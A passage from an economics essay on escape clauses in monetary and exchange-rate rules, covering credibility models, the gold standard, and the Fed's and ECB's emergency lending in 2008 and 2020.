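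France fits this account best. French inflation was below Germany's in 1993. After the bands widened, the franc fell only modestly and was close to its old range again within months, whereas a badly overvalued currency would probably have kept falling. Britain is a weaker case, because the pound stayed well below its old rate for years, which suggests that the old rate was too high.

Paul Krugman, in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, was sceptical of the whole approach. In older models of currency crises, a steady deterioration, such as a persistent budget deficit, dooms the peg, and the only question is when it collapses. Krugman pointed out that the newer models produce multiple equilibria by leaving such trends out. If people know that conditions will or might get worse, multiple equilibria become less likely and may disappear, because nobody wants to be the last to sell.

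Morris and Shin, in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, drop a different assumption, that all speculators see the same facts and know that the others see them too. With a little noise in what each speculator observes, only one equilibrium remains. That equilibrium depends on the state of the economy and on other factors, such as how much money speculators can move and what it costs them to trade. So a government may face a definite breaking point instead of an arbitrary one, but it can reach that point while its economy is sound enough to keep the peg if nobody attacks.

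### A clause that removes bad equilibria

An escape clause can also strengthen the rule. Christiano and Takahashi (2019), in *Discouraging Deviant Behavior in Monetary Economics*, start from a bank that follows a Taylor rule, under which it raises interest rates by more than any rise in inflation. Models with such a rule can have unwanted equilibria in which inflation spirals upward only because everyone expects it to. Christiano and Takahashi add a clause under which the bank drops the Taylor rule if inflation leaves a stated range, and controls the growth of money directly until inflation returns to that range.

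A firm that expects all other firms to raise prices sharply also knows that the bank will respond with high interest rates now and low money growth later, making borrowing very expensive after allowing for inflation. The resulting recession will lower the firm's costs, so its best choice is a low price. Every other firm reasons the same way, so the spiral never starts and, in equilibrium, the bank never uses the clause.

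Unlike Obstfeld's policymaker, who carries out the devaluation people feared, Christiano and Takahashi's bank uses its escape clause to do the opposite of what people feared.

The economist John Cochrane objected in 2011 that such clauses work only by threatening something impossible, which he called blowing up the economy. Christiano and Takahashi explain the objection with a tax example. Suppose a government must raise 0.21, and revenue is the tax rate t times employment, which equals 1 − t. A 30 percent tax rate raises that amount with employment of 0.7, and a 70 percent rate raises it with employment of 0.3. To get the better outcome, the government promises to charge 30 percent whatever happens. But if employment were only 0.3, that rate would raise 0.09 and the government couldn't pay its bills, so the promise rules out the bad outcome only by threatening something the government couldn't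 do.

If the government can cut its spending to 0.09, it can keep its promise. People who face a 30 percent tax rate want to work 0.7, so the bad outcome is no longer an equilibrium, and ruling it out doesn't require an impossible threat. Christiano and Takahashi argue that Cochrane's result comes from a similar restriction: output in his model is fixed, so no recession can bring prices down.

They also warn against setting the range too narrowly. In 2010, Andrew Atkeson and colleagues proposed that the bank switch policies whenever inflation missed a single target value. Under that rule, tiny mistakes by a few firms would trigger the switch, and the switch can be harmful if the demand for money is unstable.

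Their bank is committed to carrying out the clause, though, whereas policymakers in Obstfeld's model cannot commit. If inflation took off, a real bank would have to cause a recession on purpose, and it might prefer not to. The public would have to believe that the bank would do it anyway.

### When outsiders can't check the trigger

An independent check would also remove the trap in the worked example. If an auditor could tell a 4-point shock from no shock and block the clause in quiet years, inflation in those years would be zero whatever people expected, and expected inflation could not rise above 0.05 percent. The clause would work even with c = 0, and the expected loss would be 1.85.

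Often, however, only the bank has the information that would justify an exception. Canzoneri (1985), in *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information*, considers a bank that must forecast how much money people will want to hold. If the bank expects demand to rise by 3 percent and supplies 3 percent more money, but demand rises by only 1 percent, prices go up by about 2 percent. The public sees the inflation but not the forecast, so a bank that deliberately surprised people with the same inflation could blame its forecast.

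The public can't punish all inflation without punishing the central bank's honest mistakes, but accepting every excuse would invite cheating. Canzoneri borrows a solution from a theory of cartels, in which firms start a price war whenever the price drops below a certain level, even though they can't tell whether a member cheated or demand was weak. Similarly, the public trusts the bank until inflation passes some limit, and then expects high inflation for a while. This threat keeps the bank honest, but a large enough forecasting error will still push inflation past the limit, so the economy goes through occasional bouts of high inflation even though nobody has cheated.

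Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe derive their inflation cap by comparing two ways to discipline such a bank. Society can restrict what the bank may do today, or treat it better or worse later depending on what it did. Under a technical condition on the distribution of shocks, they find that the best arrangement uses only restrictions. Without a fixed cap, society would have to discourage the bank from asking for more inflation by threatening it with worse policy later, which would hurt society too.

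In the worked example, the best cap is about 0.1 percent, with an expected loss of 2.20, compared with 2.60 under the rigid rule. All the improvement comes from booms, when the bank wants prices to fall and the cap doesn't prevent it. The cap hardly helps in a slump, because a bank pretending to be in a slump asks for the same thing as a bank in a real one, and the cap blocks both.

Outsiders can sometimes check the bank's claim at a cost. *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) studies a rule-maker who can pay to find out what a better-informed agent knows, when that agent is biased towards doing too much. If checking is cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent chooses freely below a limit and may exceed it only by asking for a check and then doing what the check shows to be right. The rule-maker therefore pays for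 checks only where the agent's bias could do the most damage.

When checking takes more resources, the best rule may be to check moderately large requests but approve the most extreme ones without checking. An extreme action can be far beyond what an agent with an ordinary problem would want, so requesting one is fairly good evidence of a real emergency.

In the worked example, if each check adds 1 to society's loss and the bank needs one check in the slump and one in the boom, the expected loss is about 1.95. The checked clause has a lower expected loss than the cap as long as each check adds less than about 3.5.

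Checking matters when people are supposed to forgive a justified exception, which Flood and Isard's fixed penalty never does.

### The gold standard as a contingent rule

The classical gold standard is the best-known case of a rule whose exceptions everybody could check. A country on gold promised to exchange its money on demand for a fixed weight of gold. Bordo and Kydland (1995), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, interpret this promise as a contingent rule, under which a government could suspend the promise in a major war, print money and borrow, on the understanding that it would restore the old rate, or parity, afterward. Britain suspended in 1797, during its wars with revolutionary France, and resumed at the old parity in 1821. The United States suspended in the first year of the Civil War and resumed at the old parity in 1879.

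Anyone could see whether there was a war, and a finance minister who only wanted looser monetary policy could hardly fabricate one. The expected return to gold at the old parity also helped the government borrow during the war. People who lent it paper money could hope to be repaid in money worth its full value in gold, so they would accept a lower interest rate than if the old parity had been abandoned permanently.

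Argentina's use of the exception lacked these features. The country left gold in 1885, in peacetime. When it returned in 1899, the paper peso was worth less than half its former value in gold.

Economists disagree about whether the wartime suspensions belonged to the rule. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, regard the gold standard as the strongest form of commitment to a fixed rate, but they count a suspension after a severe shock as reneging. The evidence can't easily settle this, because the war exception was mostly an unwritten understanding. The best argument for Bordo and Kydland's view that the suspensions were part of the rule is that lenders and governments behaved as if the exception existed, and that Britain and the United States returned to gold. Anyone who counts a suspension as a broken promise has to explain why it did so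 little lasting damage to the promise's credibility.

### Who makes a departure costly

The models assume a penalty for using the clause, but a government that can create a central bank can also cancel a fine. Susanne Lohmann, who devised the override model, later argued in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003) that a promise binds only if some audience notices when it is broken and can harm the promiser in return. She calls this harm an audience cost. For example, voters can remove a government, unions can demand higher wages to cover expected inflation, and investors can move their money abroad.

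A formal institution helps because it gives the audience something definite to watch. A politician who only talked about low inflation can claim that reporters misquoted him, but he can't deny sacking the head of the central bank, which makes the front page. Lohmann compares this to the difference between discussing marriage in a restaurant and saying yes in a church full of relatives.

Audiences differ in what they can understand. A mass electorate can impose the largest penalty, but it can't follow complicated excuses, and millions of voters can't coordinate on a rule that forgives some departures and punishes others. Lohmann gives the example of France after German reunification. The Bundesbank was setting interest rates for German conditions, which gave France a good economic reason to break its peg to the mark, but French voters would have seen only a humiliating devaluation.

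A small group of experts can judge an excuse but usually can't do a government much harm. From 1973 the Bundesbank announced an annual target for growth in the money stock, and it regularly missed. Each time it explained itself to unions, banks and academic economists, who understood the target and could judge the excuse, and its reputation survived. The ideal audience would combine the experts' judgment with the voters' power. Since no such audience exists, Lohmann thinks good institutions rely on several audiences that watch different things.

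In the Bundesbank's case, voters cared about inflation. The regional governments paid little attention to it but guarded the bank's legal structure, because they appointed most of its council. So when the federal government wanted to reorganise the bank in 1957 and 1992, it got roughly what it wanted, but only after delays and political trouble. This had little effect on the economy. Lohmann uses the German engineering term *Sollbruchstelle*, a part designed to break under stress so that the rest of the machine survives.

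She judges the gold standard more harshly because it was so simple that using its flexibility, and finally abandoning it, was extremely costly for the economies involved.

Lohmann's theory is hard to test. She offers two explanations of why governments so often break the conditions of International Monetary Fund loans. The lapses may be forgivable exceptions, or no audience may care enough to punish them. Both predict frequent departures with little punishment, so an outsider who sees a rule broken without consequences can't tell whether an audience forgave the breach or none cared enough to punish it. One would have to find out whether the same audience has ever punished an unjustified departure.

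An announcement alone doesn't show whether a policymaker would suffer for breaking it. Cukierman and colleagues model two kinds of policymaker, one who suffers for breaking a promise and one who doesn't. The second always makes the same promise as the first, because he loses nothing by making it. People therefore discount any promise by the chance that it comes from the second kind. The more they trust the policymaker beforehand, the more a firm commitment lowers their expectations. Cukierman and colleagues conclude that governments will make very strong commitments only once they are fairly sure of keeping them, when they may no longer need them.

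### When toughness makes the next escape more likely

Refusing to use an escape clause can make a commitment less credible, although a bank with doubtful credibility is usually advised to refuse when everyone expects it to give in, to prove that it is tough. *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers* (Drazen and Masson, 1994) shows why, using a policymaker who keeps a fixed exchange rate in good times but devalues if unemployment gets too high. If unemployment persists, refusing to devalue today raises unemployment tomorrow, which may lead even a determined government to devalue then. People who see the policymaker refuse learn that it is tough, but they also expect higher unemployment next year.

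The worked example can show the effect if a quarter of any shortfall in output carries over into the next year. In the good equilibrium, with the cost of leaving the rule at c = 1.5, the bank would normally escape in a slump, which limits the fall in output to about 1.5 percent. About 0.4 of that remains next year. Leaving the rule would then save the bank about 1.0, less than the cost of 1.5, so it stays. If the bank instead refuses to escape in the slump, output falls by about 4 percent and a full point carries over. Leaving the rule next year would then save about 2.1 even with no new shock, so the refusal leads the bank to escape in a year without an emergency.

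Masson and Drazen tested the idea on the gap between French and German interest rates, which reflects how likely investors think a devaluation of the franc is, and found support for it. Their test covers only one pair of countries, but the events of 1993 also fit the idea. France had refused to devalue since 1987 and built a reputation for firmness, yet its unemployment was above 10 percent, and traders could reasonably doubt that the government would tolerate much more.

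### What keeps the exception from swallowing the rule

A trigger that outsiders can see does the most to protect a rule, because people don't have to guess when the next exception will come. In the worked example, it lowers the cost needed to avoid the trap from about 2.2 to zero. Whoever uses the clause must also be unable to control the trigger. Unemployment is easy to see, but Masson and Drazen's policymaker partly creates it by sticking to the rule, and a run on the currency may start only because traders expect the government to give in. War comes closer to meeting both conditions, although governments sometimes start wars. The same test applies when the exception depends on a rival's conduct, as it does for some AI developers.

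If nobody can check whether the trigger has been met, only the cost of using the clause can restrain the policymaker. Obstfeld regards a suitable personal cost as necessary but not sufficient. It must be large enough to deter the policymaker even when people expect the rule to be broken. In the example, that takes four times the cost needed when people trust the rule. If the cost is too large, the policymaker won't use the clause in a disaster either. An audience that can recognize bad excuses can ease this problem by punishing only unjustified exceptions, but it must be able to harm the policymaker.

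The evidence on the expected return to the rule is mostly historical, since the standard models don't cover it. The promise to return also has its own time-inconsistency problem. After a war, the government has already spent the money it borrowed, and restoring the old parity lowers prices and raises the real burden of the debt. Britain accepted this in 1821 and again in 1925, when it returned to gold at the 1914 parity. Unemployment stayed high for the rest of the decade, and Britain left gold for good in 1931.

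## Which rules did central banks bend in 2008?

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) entered the 2008 financial crisis with an exception that, unlike the gold standard's, was written into law. It had not used this provision, Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, for more than seventy years. The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets monetary policy for the euro area, had no comparable clause. It rewrote the rules it controlled and looked for flexible interpretations of a treaty it could not rewrite.

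### Section 13(3) as it stood in 2008

The Fed normally lends only to banks and other institutions that take deposits. In July 1932, after thousands of banks had failed, Congress allowed the twelve regional Reserve Banks to lend to other borrowers in emergencies. According to Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*, Congress acted at the Fed's request, when large areas of the country had no banks left.

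The Fed's Board of Governors first had to find that circumstances were "unusual and exigent", and at least five governors had to vote for the loan. The borrower had to show that it could not get adequate credit elsewhere. The loan also had to be "secured to the satisfaction" of the Reserve Bank that made it (statute quoted in Sastry 2018).

The trigger was a judgment by the Board, and the statute defined neither adjective, so an outsider could not check it as easily as the outbreak of a war. This hardly mattered in 2008, because almost everyone agreed that the emergency was real. The vote requirement was stricter than it looks, because two of the Board's seven seats were vacant when it voted on its largest rescues, and a single dissenting governor could have blocked them.

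That left the collateral test, and the Reserve Bank itself judged whether its loans met it. The Board's general counsel later told a commission of inquiry, "You have to be pretty confident you will be repaid." The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2015) concludes that the restrictions in Section 13(3) placed few limits on what the Fed did in 2008. Congress tightened those restrictions in 2010.

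### Bear Stearns

On the evening of 13 March 2008, the managers of Bear Stearns, an investment bank with assets of about $399 billion, told the Fed that they would probably have to file for bankruptcy the next day. Bear financed much of its business with repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a firm sells securities and promises to buy them back soon after at a slightly higher price. These are in effect short-term loans, and Bear expected many of its lenders not to renew them.

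The New York Fed lent $12.9 billion that Friday through JPMorgan Chase, taking $13.8 billion of Bear's assets as collateral. Only four governors voted, because the fifth was on his way back from Helsinki. The Federal Reserve's *Report Pursuant to Section 129 of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act* explains that the Board relied on another escape clause in the Federal Reserve Act, which lets the available members act unanimously if they can't wait for an absent colleague. On Monday the New York Fed got its money back with nearly $4 million in interest.

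The loan gave Bear a weekend to find a buyer, and JPMorgan emerged as the only viable one. The bank did not want to finance about $30 billion of Bear's mortgage-related assets, so on Sunday 16 March all five governors approved a second loan. The New York Fed set up a company called Maiden Lane and lent it about $28.8 billion to buy the assets. JPMorgan lent the company another $1.15 billion and agreed to absorb the first losses. Maiden Lane repaid the Fed in June 2012, and the New York Fed's *Maiden Lane Transactions* puts the final gain, after the last sale in 2018, at about $2.5 billion.

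The Fed invoked the escape clause for both loans, though the second also involved some reinterpretation. The clause permits lending, but the Fed had in effect bought a portfolio of mortgages by lending to a company it had created for the purpose. Paul Volcker, a former Fed chairman, said that April that the Fed had gone to "the very edge of its lawful and implied powers".

### AIG

On 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the five governors approved a credit line of up to $85 billion for American International Group (AIG), an insurer with assets of just over $1 trillion. AIG had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage-related securities. As the securities lost value, the contracts required AIG to hand over more collateral, and a credit rating downgrade would have increased the amount required. By 1 October, AIG had drawn about $62 billion.

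AIG's rescue came on harsh terms. The company owed an initial fee of $1.7 billion and interest 8.5 percentage points above the rate at which banks lent to one another, and it had to give the government preferred shares convertible into 79.9 percent of its common stock. The rescued firm therefore bore most of the cost of this exception, whereas in the models the policymaker bears it. A heavy charge may discourage other firms from relying on a rescue, but it does little to restrain an official who wants to rescue them.

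AIG pledged a wide range of assets as collateral, including its shares in insurance subsidiaries. The Reserve Bank was satisfied with this collateral, although the Federal Reserve Board, in its report to Congress, called any estimate of what it would fetch speculative. The Board still expected no net cost to taxpayers.

The first loan was not enough, so the Fed offered another $37.8 billion in October. In November it created Maiden Lane II and III to buy troubled securities from AIG's subsidiaries and trading partners. Including money from the Treasury, the government's commitments to AIG reached about $182.3 billion.

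AIG and the Maiden Lane companies repaid all the Fed's loans by June 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* calculates that the Fed gained about $35.6 billion on its part of the rescue. But AIG repaid the Fed partly with money from the Treasury's Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which Congress had created in October 2008, and the Treasury lost about $12.5 billion on its share. Together they gained about $23.1 billion in cash, not counting the full economic cost of the risk. Because some of the money came from TARP, the repayment is weaker evidence that the Fed's collateral was good than it first appears.

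The Fed invoked its escape clause to make the loans, but the courts never settled whether the share stake was legal. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder owned by the insurer's former chief executive, sued the government. In 2015 a trial judge ruled that the Fed had no authority to demand the shares, which would make the stake a breach of the rule, but he awarded no damages. In 2017 an appeals court ordered him to vacate the judgment and dismiss the case because Starr lacked standing.

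### Lending to whole markets

The Fed also used Section 13(3) to lend to groups of firms through facilities with published terms. The table shows the five it used. The Fed created a sixth, for money market funds, but nobody drew on it.

| Facility | Announced | What it did | Approximate peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term Securities Lending Facility | March 2008 | Lent Treasury securities to investment banks against riskier ones | $235 billion |
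| Primary Dealer Credit Facility | March 2008 | Lent cash overnight to the same firms | $150 billion |
| Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility | September 2008 | Financed banks that bought assets from money market funds facing withdrawals | $150 billion |
| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | October 2008 | Bought short-term debt from companies | $350 billion |
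| Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility | November 2008 | Financed investors in securities backed by car, student and other loans | $50 billion |

The Fed recovered its money with interest from all five, and it had closed them to new lending by the middle of 2010.

The Fed's market-wide lending facilities were invocations too, and they came closer to what the drafters of an escape clause might want, since any firm that met the terms could apply. The facility for commercial paper, which is short-term company debt, required some reinterpretation of the rules because much of the paper had no collateral behind it. The Fed charged an extra fee and treated that as security. The line between markets and single firms was not always clear. AIG borrowed up to $16.1 billion from the commercial paper facility, at lower rates than on its own rescue loans, and the public learned the details only after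 Congress ordered the Fed to publish them.

### Lehman Brothers, the exception not made

Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, lost its funding during the week of 8 September 2008. Barclays, a British bank, nearly bought it, but the deal failed on Sunday 14 September because British regulators would not waive a shareholder vote. Lehman filed for bankruptcy at 1:45 the next morning. The Fed kept to its ordinary rule for the parent company, but it lent Lehman's New York brokerage between $20 billion and $28 billion for a few days, until Barclays bought most of the brokerage.

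Fed officials say the law prevented them from rescuing Lehman. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, said in 2009 that Lehman's collateral fell well short of the loan it needed and that the Fed could not lend without security. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2010 that the Fed could have saved the firm only by breaking the law.

Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, disputes this on both counts, arguing that the Fed had the authority to lend and that a perceived lack of authority was not why it refused. In his simplest calculation, Ball assumes the worst possible run, in which Lehman must immediately repay everything except unsecured debt that isn't due for at least a year. Lehman owed about $570 billion, including $115 billion of this longer-term debt, so it would need $455 billion. He estimates that its assets were also worth about $570 billion, and all of them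 could serve as collateral once the secured lenders were repaid. The collateral would therefore exceed the loan by $115 billion.

Ball thinks Lehman would have needed about $88 billion to keep operating for weeks or months, and it had at least $131 billion of assets that the Fed's facility for investment banks accepted. The Fed did not let Lehman's London brokerage borrow there. It let the New York brokerage pledge only assets that had been on its own books on Friday 12 September, so that brokerage could not gather collateral from the rest of the firm. A week later the Fed opened the same facility to the London brokerages of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch.

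The records of the discussions before the bankruptcy contain little about Lehman's collateral and nothing about legal obstacles under Section 13(3). On 23 September, Bernanke explained the decision to Congress by saying that investors had had time to prepare, and did not mention the law. He first gave the legal explanation on 7 October, and later said he regretted not being more straightforward in September. When the Commission asked him for the dollar size of the collateral shortfall, he didn't provide it. Ball concludes that the main decision-maker was Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, who had been criticized for earlier rescues and said, "I can't be Mr. Bailout." Paulson had no legal authority over Fed loans.

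The strongest objections concern what Lehman was worth. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* cites an estimate by William Cline and Joseph Gagnon that Lehman's liabilities exceeded its assets by $100 billion to $200 billion. In Ball's worst-case run, the margin of safety equals the long-term debt plus the firm's net worth. At a net worth of −$100 billion, the collateral exceeds the loan by $15 billion, but at −$200 billion it falls $85 billion short. The smaller loan is less sensitive to asset values, since the assets behind it could lose almost a third of their value and still cover it.

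In 2008, Section 13(3) did not require borrowers to be solvent. *Money and Banking* nevertheless argues that a central bank should not lend to an insolvent firm, because the central bank is repaid before other creditors and short-term lenders escape at those creditors' expense. Once people know that insolvent firms can borrow, they will also suspect every borrower, and healthy firms will stay away. It also doubts that a rescue would have prevented the wider crisis. By one measure, US financial firms already had a capital shortfall of more than $900 billion by the end of July.

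Legal scholars disagreed about whether the collateral test could bind the Fed. Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…* quotes Peter Conti-Brown, who calls the idea of a statutory barrier "pure spin" because the Fed's authority was broad and no court or other body could enforce its limits. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Philip Wallach answers that the Fed had to believe sincerely that its collateral was sound, and so could not lend to a firm it judged deeply insolvent. Conti-Brown still doubts that he would have acted differently under the political pressure the officials faced.

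Ball's evidence about what officials did is more convincing than any estimate of Lehman's worth. The test was whether the New York Fed was satisfied, but its general counsel testified that nobody there seriously considered a loan to the parent company. A test that nobody seriously applied is unlikely to have decided the matter. The Fed lent to AIG under the same statute two days later. In the model's terms, either officials had learned how much damage a failure could do, or the political cost of a rescue had changed. The models hold that cost fixed, but it seems to have risen after the Bear Stearns rescue and fallen once markets had seen the effects of Lehman's failure.

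### Criticism of the exceptions, and the defence

After the Fed protected Bear Stearns's creditors in March, Lehman's creditors had some reason to expect help too. Such expectations create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. Verret (2021) argues that facilities under Section 13(3) make this problem especially serious, and that in a crisis the Fed often ignores the legal limits on its powers.

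Chari (2022), in *Larry Ball's The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, accepts that the Fed could have rescued Lehman but considers it reasonable to think that it should not have. He thinks the real problem is that governments cannot commit themselves to refusing rescues, so they should regulate firms before a crisis. Such regulation would serve the same purpose as the law against building on a flood plain in Kydland and Prescott's example, where the government cannot commit to withholding flood protection once people have built houses there.

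Other critics objected that an unelected body had chosen which firms to help. Much of the money lent to AIG passed quickly to its trading partners, who might have recovered less in a bankruptcy. Many of their names became public only under pressure from Congress. William Poole, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, told Congress in 2012 that it, not the Fed, should decide how to use the government's credit.

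John Taylor, the Stanford economist for whom the Taylor rule is named, made the broadest charge. In his 2009 book *Getting Off Track*, he argued that the Fed had abandoned predictable policy twice. It kept interest rates below what his rule prescribed in the years before the crisis, then rescued some firms and not others without saying how it chose. As evidence, he pointed to the interest rates at which banks lent to one another. Strains there grew only modestly in the first days after Lehman's failure, but rose sharply after officials asked Congress for a huge rescue fund with few details. The timing is suggestive but not conclusive, because the AIG rescue and a run on money market funds happened in the same days. Taylor accepted some exceptions, but wanted the government to write down in advance when a firm could get exceptional support.

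The defence is that there was no time to do this. Walker (2016) argues that the financial system would have crashed if Bear Stearns or AIG had failed and the government had not also guaranteed bank debts. The loans were repaid, although Ball notes that the Fed might have lost heavily on Bear's assets if markets had recovered less strongly. In Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, Wallach finds improvisation understandable in March 2008 but criticises officials for never settling on clear principles afterwards.

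### The ECB without an escape clause

Article 123 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids monetary financing, which means the ECB may not lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them. The ban protects the ECB from pressure to create money for government spending. The treaty contains an exception that lets governments jointly help a member state hit by exceptional events beyond its control, and they used it in May 2010. The ECB had no similar exception to Article 123, and every member state would have had to ratify a change to the article.

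The ECB's lending rules were easier to alter. It must lend to banks against "adequate" collateral, but it decides for itself what is adequate. In October 2008 it amended its rules to lower the minimum credit rating for most assets from A− to BBB−, at first until the end of 2009, and later extended the change. Its president, Jean-Claude Trichet, said in January 2010 that the ECB would not change its collateral rules for the sake of any one country. On 3 May, after a rating agency had cut Greek government bonds to junk, the ECB amended the rules again, suspending the minimum rating for those bonds alone, with no end date.

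A week later the ECB began to buy government bonds from investors under its Securities Markets Programme. Article 123 forbids buying "directly" from governments, which the ECB read as allowing it to buy on the secondary market, where investors trade existing bonds. It argued that panic in some countries' bond markets was preventing its interest-rate decisions from affecting borrowers there. By early 2012 it held about €220 billion of these bonds, nearly half of them Italian.

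This was a reinterpretation of the rules. Axel Weber, the president of the Bundesbank and a member of the ECB's governing council, publicly criticised it within days. One danger was that governments would back away from reforms once the ECB was buying their bonds. In August 2011 Trichet and his designated successor, Mario Draghi, wrote privately to the Italian prime minister to ask for reforms, and the ECB started buying Italian bonds a few days later. The government soon began to retreat from parts of its austerity plan, and the ECB had no formal agreement to hold it to.

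In July 2012, when Spain's ten-year borrowing cost had passed 7 percent, Draghi promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the ECB announced its next programme, Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), under which it could buy unlimited amounts of a country's shorter-term bonds if the country accepted a programme of reforms with the European rescue fund. The ECB has never bought a bond under OMT, yet Spain's borrowing cost had fallen to a little above 5 percent by the end of the year. Investors' fear that a country would leave the euro had raised its borrowing costs, which made leaving more likely, like the expected devaluations in Obstfeld's model. The ECB's promise worked against that loop, much as the escape clause does in Christiano and Takahashi's model.

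### The Gauweiler judgment

Peter Gauweiler, a Bavarian politician, and others challenged OMT before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which in 2014 made its first referral to the EU's Court of Justice. Hinarejos (2015) explains that the German judges thought the programme was economic policy, which belongs to governments, and that it broke the ban on monetary financing.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both objections on 16 June 2015 in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2015). It held that the programme was monetary policy because its aim was to make monetary policy work across the whole euro area, and that side effects on governments' finances did not turn it into economic policy. The Court also held that Article 123 allows the ECB to buy bonds from investors, but not in a way that has the same effect as buying from the government. Investors who were certain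 that the ECB would buy new bonds from them would be mere intermediaries, so the ECB had to leave a minimum period between a bond's issue and its purchase, and could not announce its purchases beforehand.

In a 2016 study for the Stiftung Marktwirtschaft, the Kronberger Kreis, a group of German economists, protested that the ruling removed the limits of the ECB's mandate and seriously weakened the ban on monetary financing. The German court nevertheless accepted the ruling in June 2016 and made the safeguards conditions for the Bundesbank's participation. Outside judges therefore reviewed the ECB's reading of its rule before it had bought any bonds under OMT, whereas no final ruling settled whether the Fed had lawfully taken AIG's shares.

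However, a central bank can rely on a reinterpretation again without first meeting a set condition. The ECB began buying government bonds across the euro area in March 2015, three months before the judgment, this time on the grounds that inflation was too low.

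## What was different in 2020, and did the exceptions end?

When the pandemic shut down much of the economy in March 2020, the Fed was working under a different version of Section 13(3) from the one it had used for Bear Stearns and AIG. Congress had rewritten it in July 2010 in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. The ECB still had no emergency clause and again relaxed rules it had made itself.

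### How Congress rewrote the clause

Congress left the trigger and the five-vote requirement alone. The changes concern who may borrow and who else has to agree.

The old clause let the Fed lend to any individual, partnership or corporation. The new one allows lending only through a programme with "broad-based eligibility" that provides liquidity to the financial system. A programme that takes assets off one company's books, or saves one company from bankruptcy, doesn't qualify. The Fed may not lend to insolvent borrowers, and needs the Treasury secretary's approval before opening a programme. It must also report to committees of both houses of Congress.

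The Federal Reserve (2015) did not settle the details until it issued its final rule in December 2015. Several people who commented on the draft had pointed out that, because the act referred to "a single and specific company", the Fed might put two failing firms into one programme and call it broad. The final rule requires at least five eligible borrowers and forbids programmes designed to save any number of specific firms, so a joint facility for Bear Stearns and AIG would also be illegal. The rule also requires a penalty interest rate, and the Fed must publish its reasons within seven days of authorizing a programme.

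Each programme closes one year after its first loan or its latest renewal, unless five governors vote to renew it and the Treasury secretary agrees. Either side can therefore let the exception lapse by not acting. Congress restrained the central bank with this veto and expiry date, rather than with a penalty as Flood and Isard did.

One gap remained because Dodd-Frank neither authorized nor prohibited lending through companies the Fed creates, as in the Bear Stearns rescue (Labonte 2021, *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19*, Congressional Research Service). The 2015 rule still allowed this. In 2020, such companies allowed the Fed to buy corporate bonds, which the Federal Reserve Act does not otherwise let it do.

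### How much the Fed announced and how much it lent

The Fed opened nine emergency programmes in 2020. Four, including those for commercial paper and investment banks, were revised versions of programmes from 2008. The other five were new, and most of them extended the Fed's support well beyond the financial system, to large companies, medium-sized businesses, and states and cities.

Congress also backed the lending through the CARES Act, the relief law of 27 March 2020, which gave the Treasury up to $500 billion, most of it to support Fed programmes. The Treasury invested in the companies that the Fed set up, so that the Treasury would take the first losses instead of the Fed. This helped the Fed meet the legal requirement to protect taxpayers, although taxpayers would still bear those losses through the Treasury. Elected politicians had therefore voted for a large part of the exception,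 which had hardly been true of the rescues of March and September 2008.

The table shows the programmes that relied on CARES Act money.

| Programme | What the Fed did | Announced limit | Peak outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two corporate credit facilities | Offered to buy bonds from large companies and from investors | $750 billion | $14.1 billion |
| Main Street Lending Program | Bought 95 percent of new bank loans to small and medium-sized firms and nonprofits | $600 billion | $16.6 billion |
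| Municipal Liquidity Facility | Bought short-term debt of states, cities and counties | $500 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility | Financed investors in securities backed by consumer and business loans | $100 billion | $4.1 billion |

The Fed used about 2 percent of the $1.95 trillion it had announced. The facility for buying new bonds directly from companies made no purchases. The municipal facility bought four bonds, from Illinois and New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority. Total lending under Section 13(3), including the programmes without CARES Act money, peaked at about $197 billion in April 2020, compared with $710 billion in the previous crisis.

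Labonte gives two possible explanations. Markets recovered soon after the announcements, so most borrowers could raise money elsewhere, and the Fed's terms were often worse than those of private lenders. Both may be true, since private lenders might not have offered good terms if markets had stayed in trouble.

The programmes also stretched the idea of an emergency loan. In some of them, the Fed committed to lend before anyone had shown that borrowers lacked private credit, and it kept lending after private markets had returned to normal. Main Street borrowers paid no interest for a year and no principal for two. Jerome Powell, the Fed's chairman, said in May 2020 that the Fed had "lending powers, not spending powers". That distinction is hard to maintain if a borrower has permanently lost its customers, because it then needs income rather than a loan.

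### Why an announcement can move markets

On 23 March 2020, the Fed said it would buy corporate bonds. Their total value rose by between $500 billion and $1 trillion, although the Fed bought less than $15 billion of them. *Whatever It Takes?* (Haddad, Moreira and Muir, 2023) attributes most of this gap to what investors expected the Fed to do if things got worse.

To illustrate the mechanism with made-up numbers, suppose a bond will be worth 100 if the recession is mild, which has a probability of 0.8, and 70 if it is severe. Investors who don't worry about risk pay 94 for it. The central bank then announces a purchase programme, and each unit it buys raises the bond's price by 1 percent. Investors expect it to buy one unit in a mild recession and thirty in a severe one. The bond will then be worth 101 or 91, so its price today jumps to 99, a rise of about 5 percent. If the recession turns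 out mild, the bank buys only one unit, and anyone who compares the price rise with that purchase will think each unit is about five times as powerful as it is.

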